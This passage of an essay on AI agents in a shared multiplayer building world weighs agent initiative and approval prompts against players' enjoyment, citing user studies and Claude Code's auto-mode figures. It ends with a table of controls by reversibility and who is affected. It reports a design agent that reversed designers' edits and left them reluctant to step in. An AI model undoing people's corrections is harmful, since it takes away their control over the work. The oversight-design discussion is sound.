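An agent can also interrupt people by contributing when nobody asked. *MOSAAIC* (2025), a framework for creating with AI, separates initiative, the freedom to contribute unprompted, from autonomy, the freedom to choose what to contribute. Ines could let Mason design a bridge any way it liked, but only when she asked for one. Mason would then have autonomy but no initiative, which may suit somebody who enjoys surprises but dislikes interruptions.

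Several studies suggest that unrequested help has drawbacks. *The New Social Image* (2026) describes a workplace-team experiment in which participants reported more negative feelings when an AI team member was highly proactive, particularly when they answered as the team's leader. High proactivity reduced positive feelings even more when the AI was highly competent. One participant wanted more influence over when the AI spoke.

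The effect also depends on who is present. In *When May I Help You?* (2026), Vitry, Maeder and colleagues compared a robot that offered help with one that waited to be asked while groups solved puzzles. Participants experienced with language models solved the early puzzles faster when the robot waited. Introverts and people who had used robots before also rated the two kinds of robot differently from other participants. Waiting is a sensible default for an agent on a building server, but it can leave beginners without help. *The Agency Gap in AI-Supported Writing* (2025) points out that an assistant that only answers requests relies on the user being confident enough to direct it.

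*Design Generative AI for Practitioners* (2026) reports that designers who already know what they want prefer tools that leave them in control, and may find an AI "stubborn" if it takes the initiative while they are carrying out a plan. They also value being able to switch between exploring ideas and focused work. Mason could have an "ideas" mode for the start of a project and a "follow" mode for laying bricks, and Ines could choose between them.

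#### Control and enjoyment

The way people direct an agent can affect their enjoyment as much as the agent's freedom does. *F.A.C.U.L* (2025) tested AI companions in the shooter Arena Breakout: Infinite with 24 regular players, who compared companions that followed spoken-style orders in ordinary language, random human teammates, teammates controlled through a wheel of fixed commands, and playing alone. For overall enjoyment, players most often preferred the language-directed companions and the human teammates. The command wheel ranked lowest in most respects. The study was preliminary, was run by the companions' developers, and recorded preferences but did not measure flow.

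More adjustable controls also helped in a writing experiment. In *Composable Prompting Workspaces for Creative Writing* (2025), 18 participants used PromptCanvas, which lets people direct an AI through movable control panels, and an ordinary chat window. Immersion scores averaged 14.61 with PromptCanvas and 10.00 with chat (p = .01), and exploration scores averaged 16.83 and 11.78 (p = .02). Two-thirds of participants said they became so absorbed that they forgot about the tool.

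*Iconix* (2026) reports that an icon-design tool improved exploration, collaboration, enjoyment and people's sense that the results were worth the effort. It found no statistically significant difference in flow or creative expression, so a host can't assume that players who enjoy an agent are also more absorbed.

#### Designers and an agent on one canvas

In *When to Hand Off, When to Work Together* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2026), ten professional designers gave spoken instructions to an agent in Figma, a design program, and watched it work step by step on the same canvas. All ten said they felt they were working with the agent. Because they could see what it was doing, they could spot misunderstandings early or prepare the next part of the page while it continued.

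The agent couldn't distinguish the designers' edits from its own, and sometimes misread or reversed them. The designers then became reluctant to step in, although they still could. Permission to intervene is of little use if the agent immediately undoes the change.

The researchers built a second agent, Cleo, which tracked people's edits and decided whether to change its plan or leave the edited part alone. Twelve designers used it over two days. In 33.73% of 255 turns, the designers worked at the same time as Cleo. Some completed tasks still on its list, while others copied its unfinished work and developed the copy separately. The two studies had different participants and procedures, so they don't show how much of this behaviour came from Cleo's edit tracking. But they suggest that Ines could get more out of Mason if it detected when she had already placed the next stone.

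#### Measuring the cost on a server

None of these studies compared approval prompts with other controls in a multiplayer world, so a host has to test how much its own prompts interfere with play and creative work. Players could build similar structures, some with a prompt for every action and others with prompts only for risky changes. *AssistanceZero* (2025) offers a useful Minecraft task in which participants could see the structure they had to build but the assistant couldn't. This gives participants a reason to guide the assistant instead of letting it finish alone.

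Afterwards, the host could ask whether the checkpoints saved time, reduced the burden or disrupted flow. These questions come from *When Should Users Check?* (2025), a study of people supervising agents. A general enjoyment score would be harder to interpret. *Comparing Experiences of Speech-Driven Game Modification* (2026) notes that people may rate a session highly because they won, liked talking to a partner or enjoyed changing the game. The host should also hide a few bad requests among harmless ones to test whether people read the prompts, since an unread prompt interrupts play with no benefit.

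### Surprise against safety

Some players will object to almost any constraint because they want an agent that improvises, and frequent requests for permission would spoil their play. Some evidence supports this objection. In *Lottery and Sprint Arcade* (2026), where players edited a video game with generative AI, some treated the AI's unpredictability as a creative resource. Others used the AI to carry out a specific vision and had less use for surprises. The low ranking of the command wheel also suggests that a short fixed menu can make an AI companion less enjoyable.

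But the case against limits is much weaker than the case against constant prompts. The wheel restricted what players could ask for, while a boundary restricts what an agent can do to other people's property. The tavern keeper can still surprise her guests even if she can't burn down the inn. Too much freedom can also make play worse, as Guo and colleagues found before they limited their characters.

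The effect on immersion is harder to judge. A boundary that players notice only when an agent reaches it probably breaks the fiction less than a permission window that appears every half minute. But a padlock appearing on a castle wall could spoil a tense scene, and the studies above didn't test this. To reduce that risk, the server could show the padlock only to the wall's owner and the agent's owner.

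The opposing view is that clear limits make people more willing to experiment. If Ines knows that Mason can't leave her plot and that she can undo its work, she may let it try a tower she would otherwise think too risky. The PromptCanvas results are consistent with this, since people with more control explored more, but their control came from better tools for directing the AI, not from stricter limits on it. In the first Figma study, designers were reluctant to intervene, but this shows only that unpredictable responses discourage people.

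Claude Code users increasingly use automatic approval, but the reason is also unclear. Some may trust the agent more because they know they can interrupt it, and others may be tired of clicking. The evidence supports giving people controls that respond predictably, but it doesn't yet show that seeing a boundary makes players bolder.

### Alternatives to constant approval

**Agreeing on limits beforehand** replaces many small decisions with one. Anthropic reports that running Claude Code inside fixed boundaries reduced permission prompts by 84% in its internal use. Before Mason starts, Ines might allow it to build anywhere on her plot until ten o'clock, using only her own materials. The limits should stay narrow. If she is offered a button marked "allow everything", she may press it to finish her bridge without more prompts, so any broad permission should expire when she logs out.

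**Reversible actions** can go ahead without a prompt if somebody will notice mistakes in time. Claude Code's auto mode lets the agent edit files inside a project without a separate check because developers can review those changes in their version history. A building server's log and targeted rollback can similarly let people review and undo block changes. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) interviewed and surveyed software practitioners, who cared both whether they could undo an action and whether they could work out afterwards what had happened. An undo button should therefore show what it will change, especially if Tom has built on top of Mason's work.

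**A private draft** keeps experiments away from other people. Mason could build five versions of a bridge in a copy of the riverbank that only Ines can see, and Ines could publish one. The server would first need to check that version against the real riverbank, because somebody may have built a boathouse there in the meantime. Private drafts also prevent neighbours from joining in or objecting early.

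**Reviewing changes in a batch** gives people more context. Anthropic found that Claude Code users rejected 39% of the plans it asked them to approve, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Some of those rejections were probably over taste rather than danger, but users were at least more willing to object. If Mason outlined six risky changes together and Ines reviewed them in a minute, the review would take half as long as six separate prompts, and she would lose her place only once. People would probably give a batch of 200 changes little more attention than 200 prompts.

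**Light steering** lets people influence an agent when they choose, as with whisper, the short hint in Guo and colleagues' game. One player interviewed called the character "my child" and liked having a companion without daily chores. That is only one person's view, and the team didn't compare whisper with direct commands or with leaving characters alone.

**Prompts for irreversible or shared changes** interrupt people when their judgement is most useful. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), which draws on Anthropic's customer interviews, describes an engineer who used automatic checks for all his coding but reviewed comments on colleagues' work himself before they went out. A manager at another company configured the system not to approve messages to other people. Anthropic chose these customers to promote auto mode, but their exceptions also make sense for a shared world.

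Requiring an agent's owner to approve every line would spoil a conversation. The other player's consent at the start is enough for ordinary talk, and the owner can be asked to approve only unusual acts, such as revealing a private message. For other actions, a host can start with this table and choose the stricter control when in doubt.

| Can people undo it? | Affects only the owner | Affects a few people who can answer | Affects the whole server or people who can't answer |
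|---|---|---|---|
| Easily, such as placing a block | No prompt; a log and an undo button | Limits agreed beforehand, with no prompts inside them | A private draft, then one review by the host |
| With effort, such as clearing a large area | A batch review by the owner | One request for the whole job to each person affected | A private draft, advance notice and the host's approval |
| No, such as revealing a secret | A prompt to the owner every time | A prompt to the owner and each person affected | No agent action; a person must decide and carry it out |
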